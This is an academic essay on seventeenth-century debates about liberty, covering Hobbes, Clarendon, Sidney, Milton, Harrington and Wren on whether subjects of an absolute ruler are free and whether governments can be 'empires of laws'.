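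For Hobbes, a conqueror's right over the people he has beaten comes from their promise, not from the victory itself. A captive whom the victor keeps in irons or in a prison has made no promise, so he owes nothing. Hobbes explains in *De Cive* that a master who chains a man plainly does not believe the man is under any obligation. He calls such a captive a slave, and says that he may break out, and kill his master or carry him off, without injustice. A captive who has promised not to run away or use violence, and whom the victor therefore leaves unchained, is a servant and must obey.

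Baumgold (2013), in *"Trust" in Hobbes's Political Thought*, reads Hobbes's account of conquest as a heavily revised version of the Roman justification of slavery. Roman lawyers held that captives became slaves when the victor spared their lives. Hobbes denies that sparing a captive's life is enough to oblige him. The victor must also trust him, because a covenant requires one side to rely on the other's word.

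Oddly, it follows that a captive owes his master less the more harshly he is treated, but becomes a servant who owes him everything once the master takes off his chains. The master may then use the servant's goods, labour and children as he sees fit and, according to *De Cive*, may sell the servant or leave him to someone in a will. If the master kills him for disobeying, the servant is the author of his own death, just as a subject is when his sovereign kills him.

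Hobbes openly compares subjects to servants. In *Leviathan* he says that a master has the same rights over his servants as a sovereign has over his subjects. He supports this with the prophet Samuel's warning to the Israelites about what a king would take from them, which ends "you shall be his servants". In *De Cive* he asks what distinguishes a free subject from a servant, and answers that a free man serves only the commonwealth, while a servant also serves a fellow subject. Apart from this and a free man's better prospects, Hobbes cannot see what a mere servant has to complain of about his liberty, since his master feeds him, keeps him from harming himself, and asks only that he accept being ruled.

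Hobbes accepted much of what the neo-Roman writers said about life under an absolute king. He agreed that subjects are like household servants to their king, with no property they can claim against him. The neo-Roman writers called such a servant a slave even if he was not in chains. Hobbes used "slave" only for a man in chains, so by his definition it was false that all subjects of a monarch are slaves.

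### Clarendon's objection

The most searching contemporary criticism of this argument came from Clarendon, a royalist who had served Charles I and Charles II and had known Hobbes for many years. He wrote the *Survey* in 1670, while in exile in France. He preferred monarchy to every other form of government and denied that kings receive their power from the people. In his view, kings once held absolute power by nature but found that it left them poor and undefended, so they granted their subjects property and liberties for their own good. He thought kings should keep to what they had granted.

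Clarendon mainly attacks Hobbes's list of the things that subjects are free to do, such as buy and sell or choose a trade. He wonders why Hobbes did not add the liberty to wear clothes of whatever fashion one likes. He then argues that even the liberties on the list are empty, because buying and selling serve no purpose if the sovereign can at once take the goods from the buyer, and nobody can really choose a home or a trade if the sovereign can order him to another as soon as he has chosen. His general reason, given in an earlier chapter, is that wealth consists less in what a person enjoys at present, especially if that depends on "the casual pleasure of any man", than in security for the future.

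Clarendon also warns that the doctrine is dangerous to kings, because a prince's own sword will not save him if no one else will defend him. He quotes the Roman philosopher Seneca, who lived under Nero, as saying that a king is not safe where nothing is safe from the king. He then uses one of Hobbes's own principles, that people act on their opinions about what will do them good or harm. Clarendon argues that if subjects come to believe that their ruler may justly take everything they have, they will conclude that obeying him is more dangerous than disobeying, which will lead to the civil war that Hobbes wanted to prevent.

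Hobbes's books supply a good reply to Clarendon. A permission that the sovereign could withdraw is still a permission until he withdraws it. The woman really does buy the loom and weave on it. Clarendon shows only that the king could send her somewhere else as soon as she has settled, but he writes as if the king were certain to do so.

Hobbes could also reply that Clarendon has nothing more secure to put in place of such a permission. A royal charter is only words, and Hobbes says that words can protect people only through the force of the public sword. Anyone who could make the king keep his promise would hold greater power than the king and could take the loom himself. *De Cive* follows this regress until it reaches someone whose power nobody limits. Looking for a title with a more respectable origin would not help either, because Hobbes thought there was scarcely a commonwealth in the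 world "whose beginnings can in conscience be justified", and the crown that Clarendon served traced its own right to William the Conqueror.

Finally, Hobbes can say that life without a sovereign is worse. Outside a commonwealth anyone may rob or kill anyone else, while inside it "none but one" may. That one, the sovereign, has reasons to hold back, since no king can be rich or secure if his subjects are poor. Hobbes admits that a king may still strip a subject of everything to enrich a favourite, and calls this a great and inevitable inconvenience, but he thinks assemblies do it too. He compares self-love to a magnifying glass that makes every small payment to the government look like a great grievance.

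Hobbes wins the argument about the word "liberty", because the woman under an absolute ruler is at liberty to buy a loom. Clarendon has shown only that buying one might be unwise. But this is still a serious criticism, because Hobbes says that people set up a sovereign for the sake of security. He promises in *De Cive* that everyone in a commonwealth can be sure of the fruit of their labour, but on his own account they are secure only against one another, not against the sovereign. This matters for buying land, learning a trade and bringing up a child, which all take years to bring a benefit. Clarendon makes the same point about merchants, who will not send out ships if the king may justly seize the cargo when it comes home.

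Some titles to property are much safer than others, even though every title depends in the end on somebody's force. A king who can seize a ship only by overriding his judges and finding officers willing to break the law will do it less often than a king whose right to seize it everyone accepts. Clarendon observes that subjects put up with an occasional seizure as an abuse that the king will one day correct, but would not put up with it if the king claimed it as a right.

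Hobbes's regress argument is weaker than he thought, because two bodies that need each other's cooperation can each limit the other without either being the greater. Hobbes would reply that this division of power led to war in 1642. He may be right about England, although Clarendon, who took part in those events, blamed ambitious men rather than any belief in divided power. But the United States has divided these powers since 1789 and has had one civil war, so division does not always lead to war. An absolute sovereign is therefore not the only alternative to a war of everyone against everyone.

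Hobbes saw that subjects might not defend such a ruler. At the end of *Leviathan* he added a new law of nature, that everyone must do what he can to protect in war the authority that protects him in peace. He hoped that the universities would teach his doctrine, so that people would understand what they stood to lose. But he also said that most people lack the foresight to see distant miseries coming, and if so, few will risk their lives for a king because of a long argument about the dangers of anarchy. Clarendon's claim that no civilised prince in Europe would last a year after announcing Hobbes's doctrine is only a guess, but a reasonable one on Hobbes's own view of human nature.

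## The neo-Roman argument that living at another's will is slavery

Clarendon thought that Hobbes's subjects would be insecure, but the neo-Roman writers thought that they would be slaves, even under a ruler who never took anything from them. They borrowed the word from Roman law, in which a slave with a kind master might live better than other slaves but was still a slave.

### Slaves and sons in Roman law

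The emperor Justinian's *Digest*, issued in 533, takes its rule that everyone is either free or a slave from the jurist Gaius (translated by Scott, 1932, in *The Digest or Pandects*). The jurist Marcianus adds that all slaves share one condition, so no slave is more or less of a slave than another.

A master had the power of life and death over his slaves and owned whatever they acquired. Second-century emperors set some limits on how masters could treat their slaves. Hadrian banished a woman named Umbricia for five years because she had treated her slaves atrociously for trivial reasons. Under Antoninus Pius, a man who killed his own slave without cause faced the same punishment as if he had killed someone else's. When Julius Sabinus's slaves took refuge at the emperor's statue, Pius told the governor to hear their complaints and, if Sabinus had abused them, to have them sold.

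These slaves could hope at most for a better master. Pius insisted in the same ruling that the power of masters should remain unimpaired. A slave whose master abandoned him while he was on trial for his life remained a slave even if the court acquitted him.

The neo-Roman writers needed this example because it separates being a slave from being treated badly. But Gaius also divides people into those who are their own masters and those who are under someone else's control, and this division does not match the one between free people and slaves. Slaves are under someone else's control, but so are the children of Roman citizens, even as adults. A son in his father's power could hold public office, but he could not make his father release him, and what he acquired belonged to his father. He was still a free man, so in Roman law a person could be in another's power without being a slave. Hobbes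 used this point when he remarked that the Latin word for children also means free people.

A neo-Roman writer can reply that fathers are a special case. As West explains, Sidney spends the first chapter of his *Discourses* arguing that a father's power is entirely different from a ruler's. That may be right, but it means that being in someone's power makes a person a slave only if the power is of a certain kind. The neo-Roman writers were using a legal example to make a moral argument, and they could not prove it from Roman law alone.

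The *Digest* also contains a definition of liberty that sounds more like Hobbes's than his opponents'. The jurist Florentinus defines liberty as the natural power to do whatever one wishes unless force or law prevents it. He then defines slavery as an institution that subjects one person to another's control, contrary to nature. The first definition concerns what stops a person and the second concerns who controls him, so they are not opposites.

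Amunátegui Perelló (2020), in *El Digesto y su definición de libertad*, traces the Digest's definition of liberty to the Stoic philosophers and finds it out of place in a discussion of legal status. A kidnapped Roman could do little that he wished, but he was still legally free and could go to court to prove it. In Plautus's comedies, girls raised as slaves turn out to be stolen free children and so can marry the hero. Conversely, the slave of an indulgent master is rarely stopped from doing as he likes, but he is still legally a slave.

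Neither side could claim the whole of Roman law. Hobbes could have quoted Florentinus, whose mention of both force and law covers freedom from physical restraint and freedom from obligation. The neo-Roman writers relied instead on the law of slavery, and had to show that a king's subjects were more like slaves than sons.

### From the slave to the subject

Parker's *Observations* of 1642 describes a people who need one man's consent for every law as already in bondage. It also extends the idea of being one's own master from persons to nations. Parker accepts that every state must contain an arbitrary power. He thinks a state's arbitrary power over itself is as harmless as a man's absolute power over himself, because nobody hates himself. He sees danger when one man or a few men hold the power, but Parliament, he says, is neither one nor few, but the state itself.

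Most English people could not vote for that parliament, and it could tax and imprison them as the king had. In *Liberty, Slavery and Dependency*, a comment on Skinner's most recent book about this tradition, Laborde (2025) says that neo-Roman writers worried so much about a single master that they neglected to explain how citizens could avoid living at the equally arbitrary will of a majority. Parker's answer, that a people cannot be its own oppressor, works only if all its members have the same interests.

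Milton makes the argument about unused power more clearly in *The Tenure of Kings and Magistrates* (1649). He says that a nation has only the appearance of freedom if it cannot remove its rulers, or change its form of government when it has urgent reasons. Its people may hold their heads high, but they are slaves and vassals living on another lord's estate. He adds that this is true even if the lord's government is "not illegal, or intolerable", because the people still hold their country as his tenants.

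Milton wrote *The Tenure of Kings and Magistrates* to defend the trial of Charles I, who had fought a war against his own parliament, so he was not describing a harmless king. He also did not apply his test to the new government, although in 1649 the English could not have removed either the parliament or the army that had purged it. Thomas Luxon observes in his introduction to the Dartmouth edition that Milton never considers whether either body could speak for a free people.

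Nedham argues in *The Excellencie of a Free-State* that getting rid of a king may not be enough to make a people free. When the Romans drove out their kings, they were free only in name, because the Senate kept the power. They became free when they won assemblies and officers of their own. Liberty, which Nedham distinguishes from permission to do as one pleases, includes good laws, easy access to justice, the power to change governments, and a regular succession of freely elected parliaments. A people could have the first two under a benevolent king, but not the others.

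Sidney states the argument most fully. In his *Discourses*, he defines a slave as a man who has no control over himself or his property and "enjoys all at the will of his Master". If people who hold everything by the grace of a prince are not slaves, he says, then there is no such thing as a slave. In section 21 of the third chapter, he says that chains, beatings and hard labour can make a slave's life worse, yet "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world".

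The argument these writers share can be set out as follows.

1. A slave is someone whose person and goods are at a master's disposal.
2. A slave with a kind master is still a slave, and is not free.
3. So it is the master's power that makes a slave unfree, however he uses it.
4. An absolute ruler has the same power over his subjects.
5. So the subjects of an absolute ruler are not free, however he rules.

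Clarendon would have rejected the fourth premise, because he thought kings ought to respect the rights they had granted. Hobbes accepted the fourth premise but rejected the first, because he called a man a slave only if he was in chains or prison.

The step from the second premise to the third is the weakest. Almost everyone agrees that the slave of a kind Roman master was unfree, but perhaps for different reasons. The slave could own nothing, and if he walked away his master could have him brought back. These obstacles existed however kind the master was, so a follower of Hobbes can say that they made the slave unfree. Because the slave was restrained as well as in his master's power, his case does not settle whether the power alone made him unfree. A better test would be a slave whose master lets him keep his wages, travel, and leave for good, and keeps the right to call him back but does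 not use it. Many people would hesitate to call this man either free or a slave.

Hobbes might also object to the words "another's will". If subjects have accepted all the sovereign's acts as their own, the will they live under is in a sense theirs. But for Sidney, a person who agrees to have a master is still a slave. He counts among slaves the man who "willingly gives his ear to be nailed to the post", a reference to the biblical servant who turns down his freedom and has his ear pierced at the door. Under Roman law, too, a man over twenty who let someone sell him so that he could share the price became a slave like any other.

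Sidney thinks consent matters, and he describes a free man as one who lives "under laws made by his own consent". But he means a people that continues to make its own laws, while Hobbes's subjects consent once and then have no further say. Sidney attacks Hobbes by name for using that single act of consent to free kings from their coronation oaths. As he reports it, Hobbes argued that the people could release the king from his oath, that they had given him all their power, and that he could therefore release himself. Sidney replies that they had given him only part of it, and that they would not have asked him to swear if they had meant him to release himself whenever he liked.

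### Filmer's claim that monarchy is the greatest liberty

Filmer claimed in *Patriarcha* that no people has more liberty than one with a king over it. He thought a king had to be above the law to protect his subjects' liberties and to soften laws that were too harsh or unclear. In a 1652 work he gave another reason, that popular governments have more laws than any others and so leave people less liberty. This is close to Hobbes's view that subjects are free where the law is silent.

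Sidney answers that Filmer has left the people with nothing to protect. If all their rights come from the prince's generosity, and he can take them back when he likes, they have no rights at all. Sidney suggests sarcastically that Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that limited the king's power, should have included a clause making it valid only for as long as the king pleased.

Sidney also argues from the way people use words. Historians had always called the Greeks free and the Persians slaves, and said that Rome gained its liberty by driving out King Tarquin. If Filmer were right, the Romans had been free under Tarquin and became slaves when he left. The Swiss, the Venetians and the Dutch would be slaves too, and the subjects of the Turkish sultan would be free. He thinks the world cannot have been so mistaken about the meaning of a word.

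This answer works against Filmer, who uses "liberty" as if everyone already agreed with him. It works less well against Hobbes, who knew how the historians used the word and blamed them for it. Greek and Roman authors called their own cities free and their enemies slaves, as one would expect whether or not it was true. Sidney's examples also involve rulers who used their power. He describes the sultan's subjects as people whose masters may beat and kill them at any time, and he plainly believes that the masters often do. Neither answer addresses the claim that free states make more laws. Harrington came closer to the point in his reply to Hobbes about Lucca.

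The Roman poet Claudian, praising a good ruler, had offered an older and more attractive version of Filmer's claim. Sidney paraphrases him as saying that liberty is no more desirable than serving a gentle master. Sidney replies that even this flatterer admitted it was service, and that the compliment would be worthless unless servitude were so great an evil that only a very good master could make up for it. This is unfair to Claudian, who denied that living under an excellent prince is slavery and wrote that liberty is never more welcome than under a good king.

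Sidney's second reply is better. Even if a wise master could give his servants enough comfort to balance the loss of their liberty, they would still have lost it, and Filmer had said that the king's power was there to preserve liberty. So Sidney allows that a slave might be well off. Whether the bargain is worth making is a separate question from whether the person is free.

### What is wrong with depending on someone

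Neo-Roman writers make three complaints about dependence and seldom distinguish them. They say that it is a loss of freedom in itself, that it makes everything a person has precarious, and that it makes people servile. All three are justified when a ruler oppresses his subjects. They are harder to justify when a ruler never does anything to his subjects and wants nothing from them, and some are then weaker than others.

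When Sidney says that liberty consists solely in independence of another's will, he means that dependence is itself a loss of freedom. The slave in his definition enjoys his goods, and nobody restrains him from using them, but he has no title to them beyond his master's pleasure. This counts against West's reading of Sidney's liberty as the complete absence of external restraint, which would bring Sidney close to Hobbes.

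If the neo-Roman complaint is sound, it applies even to a ruler who does nothing. In *Section 21*, Sidney says that a man serves a master "if he must obey his commands, and depends upon his will". A ruler who wants nothing gives no commands, but his subjects would have to obey if he did, and they keep what they have only because he does not want it. Because the complaint concerns what the ruler is able to do, his conduct makes no difference to it, and stories about bad kings do not support it. It depends on the example of the kind master, and on whether that example separates the master's power from how he uses it. Pettit's modern idea of non-domination inherits this difficulty.

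Most of Sidney's reasoning concerns the insecurity of depending on a ruler's will. He argues that few people have ever been able to resist the temptations of unlimited power, and that a hereditary throne may pass to a child, a fool or a madman. Earlier in the same chapter, he shows that the sons of good rulers in the Bible turned out badly, even though their fathers had taught them by precept and example. Samuel's sons lacked his integrity, and Solomon's son lacked his wisdom. Marcus Aurelius was one of Rome's few good emperors, but his son Commodus was one of the worst, and Sidney finds no Roman family that kept producing good ones.

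In 1660, with the monarchy about to return, Milton made the same point in *The Readie and Easie Way to Establish a Free Commonwealth*. He argued that a people is unwise to rest its hopes of safety on one person, who can do no more good than another man if he is good, but can do more harm than millions of others if he is bad, with nobody to check him.

These are good reasons not to set up an absolute monarchy, but they concern risk. If a ruler were certain never to act against his subjects, their goods would be perfectly safe. If they could not know this, they would lack assurance and, as Clarendon said, have some reason to avoid long-term investments. They might come to feel secure after many quiet years, though Sidney would remind them that the ruler will die and be succeeded. Sidney's argument also assumes that rulers have appetites and favourites. A ruler without wants would have no motive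 to rob anyone, though he could still do harm by mistake.

Insecurity alone does not make someone a slave. A farmer on a flood plain may lose everything at any moment. To explain why the king's subject is a slave when the farmer is not, a neo-Roman writer has to return to the complaint that it is bad to be at the mercy of someone's will.

Sidney's own argument depended heavily on real rulers being unreliable. According to West, he was willing to grant Aristotle's point that a man of godlike virtue would be a king by nature, with a right to rule people who had not consented, but he denied that any such man could be found. If one were found, Sidney could still hold that the man's subjects were unfree, but he would no longer have an objection to their being ruled.

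**Dependence as a cause of servility.** People who depend on a powerful man's favour learn to please him. They flatter him, hide opinions he would dislike, and in time may stop forming opinions of their own. The neo-Roman writers found examples of this in Tacitus, a historian of the early Roman emperors. He describes consuls, senators and knights rushing into servitude when Tiberius came to power. He also reports that Tiberius, though he did not want the people to be free, was disgusted by the senators' flattery and used to mutter as he left the Senate that these men were fit to be slaves.

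Milton expected the same in England if the king came back. He predicted a court full of nobles and gentlemen brought up to hope for posts as stewards and grooms, and a people bowing and cringing to a man they treated as a demigod. He thought kings wanted their subjects rich enough to be worth shearing but as timid as sheep. Sidney made the point general, heading one of his sections with the claim that liberty produces virtue, order and stability, while slavery brings vice, weakness and misery. He also observes that princes usually choose advisers for their devotion rather than their fitness for the work. Flattery then harms the ruler too, because he stops hearing the truth.

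Laborde thinks this explains why merely being aware that one is subject to a master can limit one's freedom, however the master behaves. This is an important addition to the theory, because subjects can really become more cautious even when the master does nothing. But their caution depends on what they believe. A woman who does not know that she has a master will not flatter him or watch what she says, so this complaint does not show that she has lost any freedom, although the first complaint applies to her as much as to anyone else.

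People also have much less reason to be servile to a ruler who wants nothing. Milton's courtiers bow because the king has offices to give, and they would stop if he gave none. Fear of a ruler might last longer than hope of reward. Tiberius despised flattery and got it anyway, which suggests that people keep flattering a ruler who plainly dislikes it. But senators who offended Tiberius could lose their lives in treason trials, so his reign does not show how people would behave under a ruler who had never hurt anyone. They might stay cautious for a generation and then forget about him. Milton's and Sidney's examples cannot settle this, since all the rulers in them were active.

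Sidney also states the claim too generally. Elected politicians flatter voters, and employees in a republic flatter their employers. Enslaved people, who had more reason than anyone to be submissive, repeatedly rebelled.

### Women, servants and enslaved Africans

Laborde's main criticism, which she develops from Skinner's own remarks, is that writers who built their argument on comparing English subjects to slaves said very little about the people the English were actually enslaving. Sidney wrote his *Discourses* around 1680, when the Royal African Company, under a charter from Charles II, was shipping thousands of Africans a year to the colonies. He defines slaves as people whom a master has bought or captured, or who were born in his house. This definition fits those Africans exactly, but Sidney uses it to argue that Englishmen should not be slaves.

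The introduction to one modern selection from Sidney presents his book as a response to the Stuart kings' support for slavery as well as absolute monarchy. The selected passages are about kings and their subjects and contain nothing on the slave trade.

Laborde argues that the theory encouraged this silence by treating dependence as the worst thing about slavery. Owners in the colonies treated enslaved people as property and could sell them, separate them from their families and kill them. A mother whose owner sold her child would object more to the sale than to his power to make it. In the eighteenth century, when the minister Richard Price denounced subjection to the British state as slavery, his critics found the comparison easy to ridicule.

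This objection shows that the word "slave" made Sidney's argument seem stronger than it was. The word horrifies people because they associate it with chains, whippings and sales, but Sidney argues that someone can be a slave without any of these. Without them, the conclusion that the subject of a gentle king is a slave sounds much less alarming. The objection does not show that a king's subjects are free, since Sidney had already said that some kinds of servitude are much more miserable than others.

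The servility argument did more direct harm. If servitude ruins people's characters, people who have long lived in servitude may seem unfit to be free. Laborde says this made it hard to challenge the common eighteenth- and nineteenth-century view that Black people and women were not yet ready for freedom. It also led people to overlook the slave revolts, which were evidence against it.

Women were in an awkward position in the theory from the start. In the *Tenure*, Milton compares a free nation to the master of a family in his own house, whose freedom includes authority over his wife and servants. Sidney complains that absolute monarchy makes wise and experienced men depend on the will of "women, children and fools". Yet a wife who holds everything at her husband's pleasure is much like the slave of a gentle master. Mary Astell drew the comparison in 1706, asking why, if all men are born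 free, all women are born slaves. Judith Drake and Sarah Chapone also attacked the subjection of wives, and other writers extended the argument to servants who depended on an employer.

Laborde does not think the idea of liberty as independence requires slavery. Ancient citizens did have the leisure to be independent because slaves and women did the work, but Renaissance Florence was a republic and not a slave society, and some slave societies, such as colonial Brazil, were not republics. Many later writers who defined liberty as the absence of restraint were just as silent about the slave trade.

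Extending the argument to wives and servants changes it, however. A servant can leave at the end of the year, and her employer cannot sell her. She depends on him in some matters but not in others. Skinner therefore reserves "slavery" for people who are someone's property and uses "dependence" for the rest. Laborde asks whether this gives up the simple Roman division between free people and slaves. If dependence comes in degrees, so presumably does the freedom it takes away, and the subject of a mild king may be partly free. Milton and Sidney did not allow for that. Free citizens would also be only partly free, since every householder had depended on the women who raised and fed him.

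## Lucca and Constantinople: whether free institutions make each person freer

If dependence comes in degrees, a defender of free states has to show that their citizens depend on other people's wills less than a king's subjects do. Hobbes denied any such difference.

In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes argues that the liberty praised by Greek and Roman writers belonged to commonwealths and not to the people in them. An independent state may do whatever its sovereign thinks best for it, just as each man could if there were no government. Hobbes does not think this enviable, because such states live like men without a master, always close to war, with armed frontiers and cannon pointing at their neighbours. In his view, the Athenians and Romans were free only in the sense that their governments could resist or invade other peoples, and no Athenian was free to resist the government of Athens.

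Hobbes's example is Lucca, a small republic in Tuscany, which had the word LIBERTAS written in large letters on its turrets. Hobbes says nobody can infer from this that a man in Lucca has more liberty, "or Immunitie from the service of the Commonwealth", than a man in Constantinople, the capital of the Ottoman sultan. He had made the same point in *De Cive* nine years earlier without naming a city, and had added that the word would suit the gates of a city with a king just as well. Santi (2017), in *I Turchi di Omero?*, argues that Hobbes deliberately chose two cities as unlike as possible to show that all forms of government are politically equivalent. Constantinople ruled a huge and growing empire, while Lucca was a fragile town surrounded by the lands of the Grand Duke of Tuscany.

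The claim about service follows from Hobbes's theory, because every sovereign may demand whatever it thinks necessary and so no subject is exempt. But Hobbes also says that freedom is "still the same" under a king or a popular government, which is harder to reconcile with his view that subjects have more liberty where the law regulates less. He probably meant that the form of government does not determine how much liberty people have, since a sultan might make fewer rules than the council of Lucca.

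Hobbes also thought the mistake was dangerous. He says that people who take the state's liberty for their own birthright get into the habit of controlling their sovereigns, and then of "controlling those controllers", with much bloodshed. Readers in 1651 would have thought of Parliament and the army that purged it.

### Immunity from the laws and immunity by the laws

Harrington answered five years later in *The Commonwealth of Oceana*, which sets out a constitution for England under an invented name. He calls the Lucca argument "a little equivocation". He grants that a citizen of Lucca has no more immunity *from* the laws of Lucca than a Turk has from those of Constantinople, but says the same is true under all governments. Immunity *by* the laws, meaning the protection they give, is hardly the same under any two. The greatest pasha, or high Ottoman official, is a tenant of both his head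 and his estate at his lord's will, while the poorest landowning citizen of Lucca is a freeholder of both and can be controlled only by the law.

The comparison comes from English land law, under which a landlord could evict a tenant at will whenever he liked but could not evict a freeholder.

This is a better reply to Hobbes than the claim that all subjects of a king are slaves, because it uses his own word, "immunity", and does not depend on a disputed definition of slavery. It also answers Filmer's argument that popular governments leave people less liberty because they make more laws. A law that forbids officers to seize land without a court's judgment adds to the number of laws but protects the landholder.

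Hobbes could have accepted much of this. He allowed subjects to sue their sovereign under an existing law, and he could say that a citizen of Lucca is in the same position as any other subject, since his land is safe only until the sovereign council decides to take it. Harrington would deny that the council is a master. He says that every private man in Lucca helped to frame the law, and only to protect the liberty of every private man. This was not true of the real Lucca, where a closed group of noble families held power. Harrington's picture of Constantinople is also one-sided. Sultans did execute their ministers and take their estates, but ordinary subjects could bring their disputes to religious courts.

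Harrington's contrast can be stated without these two cities, however. One man can lose everything because a single person decides it, while another can lose it only under a law that many people had to agree to. Hobbes's example of Aristides is a problem even for this version, because the Athenians followed their own law when they banished him for his reputation for justice. Harrington saw the difficulty and wrote that, since those who make laws are only men, "the main question" is how a commonwealth comes to be an empire of laws at all.

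### One girl cuts and the other chooses

Harrington takes the phrase "empire of laws, and not of men" from Aristotle and Livy, and uses it to mean a government that rests on the common interest rather than the private interest of one man or a few. Hobbes had mocked the idea, saying that people obey those who they believe can kill or hurt them, and that a law is only "words and paper" without men to enforce it. Harrington replies that a magistrate is to the law what a gunner is to his cannon. He grants that a cannon without a gunner is only cold iron, but says it would be silly to conclude that an army facing a battery is afraid of one man.

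This shows that the law contributes something of its own, but it doesn't explain what keeps the gunner from aiming wherever he likes. Harrington's answer is a method that he says even girls know. Two girls sharing a cake agree that one will cut it and the other will choose. The first cuts it equally because otherwise the second will take the larger piece, so neither has to be generous. Harrington calls this "the whole mystery of a commonwealth".

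He then imagines twenty men forming a commonwealth. About six will prove wiser than the others, who will come to rely on their advice. These six should debate and propose, but the other fourteen should decide. If the six did both, they would be like a girl who cuts the cake and also chooses first, who might as well have kept all of it. In a whole nation, the six become an elected senate and the fourteen become a large representative assembly. Harrington says the sword that executes the law is "in it and not above it", because the magistrates who carry out the laws answer to the people for doing so correctly.

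The girl with the knife gets the smaller piece if she cuts unfairly, but when a senate proposes an unfair law, the people reject it and everything stays as it was, which may suit the senators very well. Letting the people decide protects them from new laws that would make them worse off, but it does not make the senate propose good ones. The fourteen also vote by majority, so eight of them can choose what is good for those eight rather than for all fourteen.

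Harrington thought that voting rules could survive only if land was suitably distributed. Hobbes had said that agreements have no force without the public sword, and Harrington asks who feeds the men holding it. An army, he writes, is "a beast that has a great belly". The sultan owns the land that feeds his soldiers, so he can ignore any agreement with his subjects. Where nobles own most of the land, the king has to keep his bargains with them. Where the people own it, and no small group owns more than the rest, the government will be a commonwealth.

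Oceana therefore has an agrarian law, which limits estates in land to £2,000 a year, mainly by making the largest landowners divide what they leave among their sons. Harrington says that "equality of estates causes equality of power", and that equality of power is the liberty of every man as well as of the commonwealth. He quotes Aristotle's remark that cities banished men by vote when they had grown too rich, and that it would be better to prevent them from growing so rich. This is the closest he comes to answering the case of Aristides, whose reputation had nothing to do with wealth.

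### Wren's defence of Hobbes

Matthew Wren, a royalist and a bishop's son, published *Considerations on Mr. Harrington's Commonwealth of Oceana* (1657) anonymously. He says he need not take up every challenge sent to Hobbes, but he will act as Hobbes's second, as if in a duel, to defend the claim that men govern and not laws, because it is so easy to defend.

Wren argues that saying laws govern is a figure of speech, like saying that Time or Death does something. A law is the declared will of someone who has power. It may outlive him, but only because his successors are presumed to want the same thing until they say otherwise. So government always lies "in the person whose Will gives a being to that law". Harrington's loaded cannon stands for that person's power, not for the law.

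Wren then turns to the girls. Someone gave them the cake to share equally, and a girl who got less than her share could complain to their schoolmistress. If they had found the cake by chance, with nobody to make them share, "the stronger of the two Girls would have eaten up the whole Cake". Wren thinks commonwealths are like this second case, because governments begin either with a father's authority over his children or with force, and neither leaves the weaker side anything to choose.

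This objection is serious because cutting and choosing is fair only if both girls keep to the agreement, and Harrington simply says that once they have agreed, "it is enough". But Wren concedes that if the stronger girl wants a drink of water with her cake, she may give the other a piece for fetching it. Similarly, a general who could take a strong town only by losing time and men will offer it good terms. A ruler who needs things from his subjects must make concessions to get them, and only one who needs nothing from them is completely absolute. Wren insists that a ruler who makes concessions still holds the whole of the government, because "without an excess in Power there can be no Government".

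Harrington and Wren both thought that the terms people live under depend on their relative strength. Wren said that Harrington's dispute with Hobbes over whether government rests on property or on power was only about words, since property is riches and riches are power. But Harrington thought an agrarian law could keep people's strength roughly equal. Wren disagreed, because he thought that government exists only because some people are much stronger than others, and that it is most secure when nobody can hope to resist it.

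Wren's advice to kings undermines this last claim. Harrington had objected that a monarch who rules by an army is never safe from it, and pointed to the janissaries, the sultan's household infantry. Soldiers' revolts had killed sultans in 1622 and 1648. Wren answers that a king should divide his guards into separate bodies under different commanders, as the kings of France did with their French, Scottish and Swiss guards, who had never caused any sedition. But a king is not physically stronger than his guards, so his safety depends on each body having to reckon with the others. Wren therefore needs to explain why armed men could hold one another in check to protect a king but not to protect citizens.

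### The later replies

Harrington replied within the year in *The Prerogative of Popular Government*, where he calls Wren "the Considerer" and defends the agrarian law at length. Wren had called that law unjust, arguing that people who are still choosing a government keep all their natural rights, so the landowners above the limit need not give way even to the interest of a whole nation. Harrington claims to find fifteen "false dice" in this argument. He says that there are at most three hundred such landowners, and that none of them would have to give up "one shovelfull of his Earth". He also fairly accuses Wren of inconsistency, since Wren advised kings to reduce any noble who towered over the others but did not let a commonwealth do the same.

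Another of Wren's objections to the agrarian law is harder to answer. If the people have the votes and weapons to keep the law in force, he says, they can also lower the limit on land whenever they like, until everyone has the same amount.

Wren renewed his attack in *Monarchy Asserted* (1659). Harrington's reply of the same year, *Politicaster*, quotes its main argument, which Wren considers as plain as the sum of the angles in a triangle. Wren argues that monarchies and commonwealths are equally governments of laws, if that means governing through the declared will of the supreme power, and equally governments of men, if we look behind the laws to the people who make them.

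Harrington replies that Wren has proved only that men, and not angels or horses, make laws. He agrees that every law comes from someone's will and that interest moves the will, but he distinguishes governments by whose interest governs. He calls it a government of laws when that is the public interest and a government of men when it is the interest of a king or a party.

Harrington's reply changes the subject. Under his new definition, a king who ruled in the public interest would provide a government of laws. Harrington thinks no king could rule that way, because a master's interest is to have servants and the servants' interest is to be free. But this is a claim about what kings want, and a particular king might want something else.

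His argument from Magna Carta is better. English kings had broken it some thirty times, he says, and the people had repaired it as often. Kings would not have sworn so many oaths to govern by law if they could not have governed otherwise. This gives "government of laws" a meaning that Wren's argument does not address. Men make the law in every state, but in some states others can restore it when someone, even a king, breaks it.

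Wren also objected that a law passed by majority is often the decision of little more than half the people. Harrington answers by imagining forty men, of whom twenty-five can see a rook's nest in a grove and fifteen cannot. The nest is still there, even though fifteen men miss it. This is a fair defence of majorities on questions of fact. But the twenty-five might also be right that they would gain by dividing up the land of the fifteen, and doing so would still harm the fifteen.

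Harrington claims to have demonstrated that the senate and the people will not quarrel if senators serve in rotation and cannot make the final decision. Under those conditions, he argues, senators have no interest separate from the people's. Rotation does give senators a reason to avoid laws they would dislike as private citizens. But a senator who will own a large estate after he leaves office still has a landowner's interests.

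Wren also argued that when two parts of a government, such as the Lords and the Commons, disagree, the one with the right to force the other to obey is the real sovereign. If neither has that right, the disagreement leads to war. Harrington answered that Wren might as well say that bodies with the power to disagree have no power to agree. The reply is witty, but Harrington did not explain what happens when they disagree.

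### Whether some power always goes unchecked

Wren's argument rests on a principle that Hobbes states in *Of Civill Lawes*: "he that can bind, can release". Hobbes applies it to the lawyers' claim that only Parliament can control the common law. He says that if someone else has the right to dissolve Parliament, that person also has the right to control it, and so to control its controlling. With this principle, we can set out in steps the regress that Hobbes had followed in *De Cive*.

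1. A law limits a ruler only if someone else can enforce it against him.
2. Whoever can enforce the law can also release the ruler from it.
3. So the enforcer has power over the ruler, and a law limits the enforcer only if a further person can enforce it against *him*.
4. This series of enforcers cannot go on for ever.
5. So it ends with someone whose power nobody limits.

The conclusion does not follow, because the principle about release still allows two bodies to check each other. If a law needs the consent of both bodies, so does its repeal, and neither can release itself from the law without the other.

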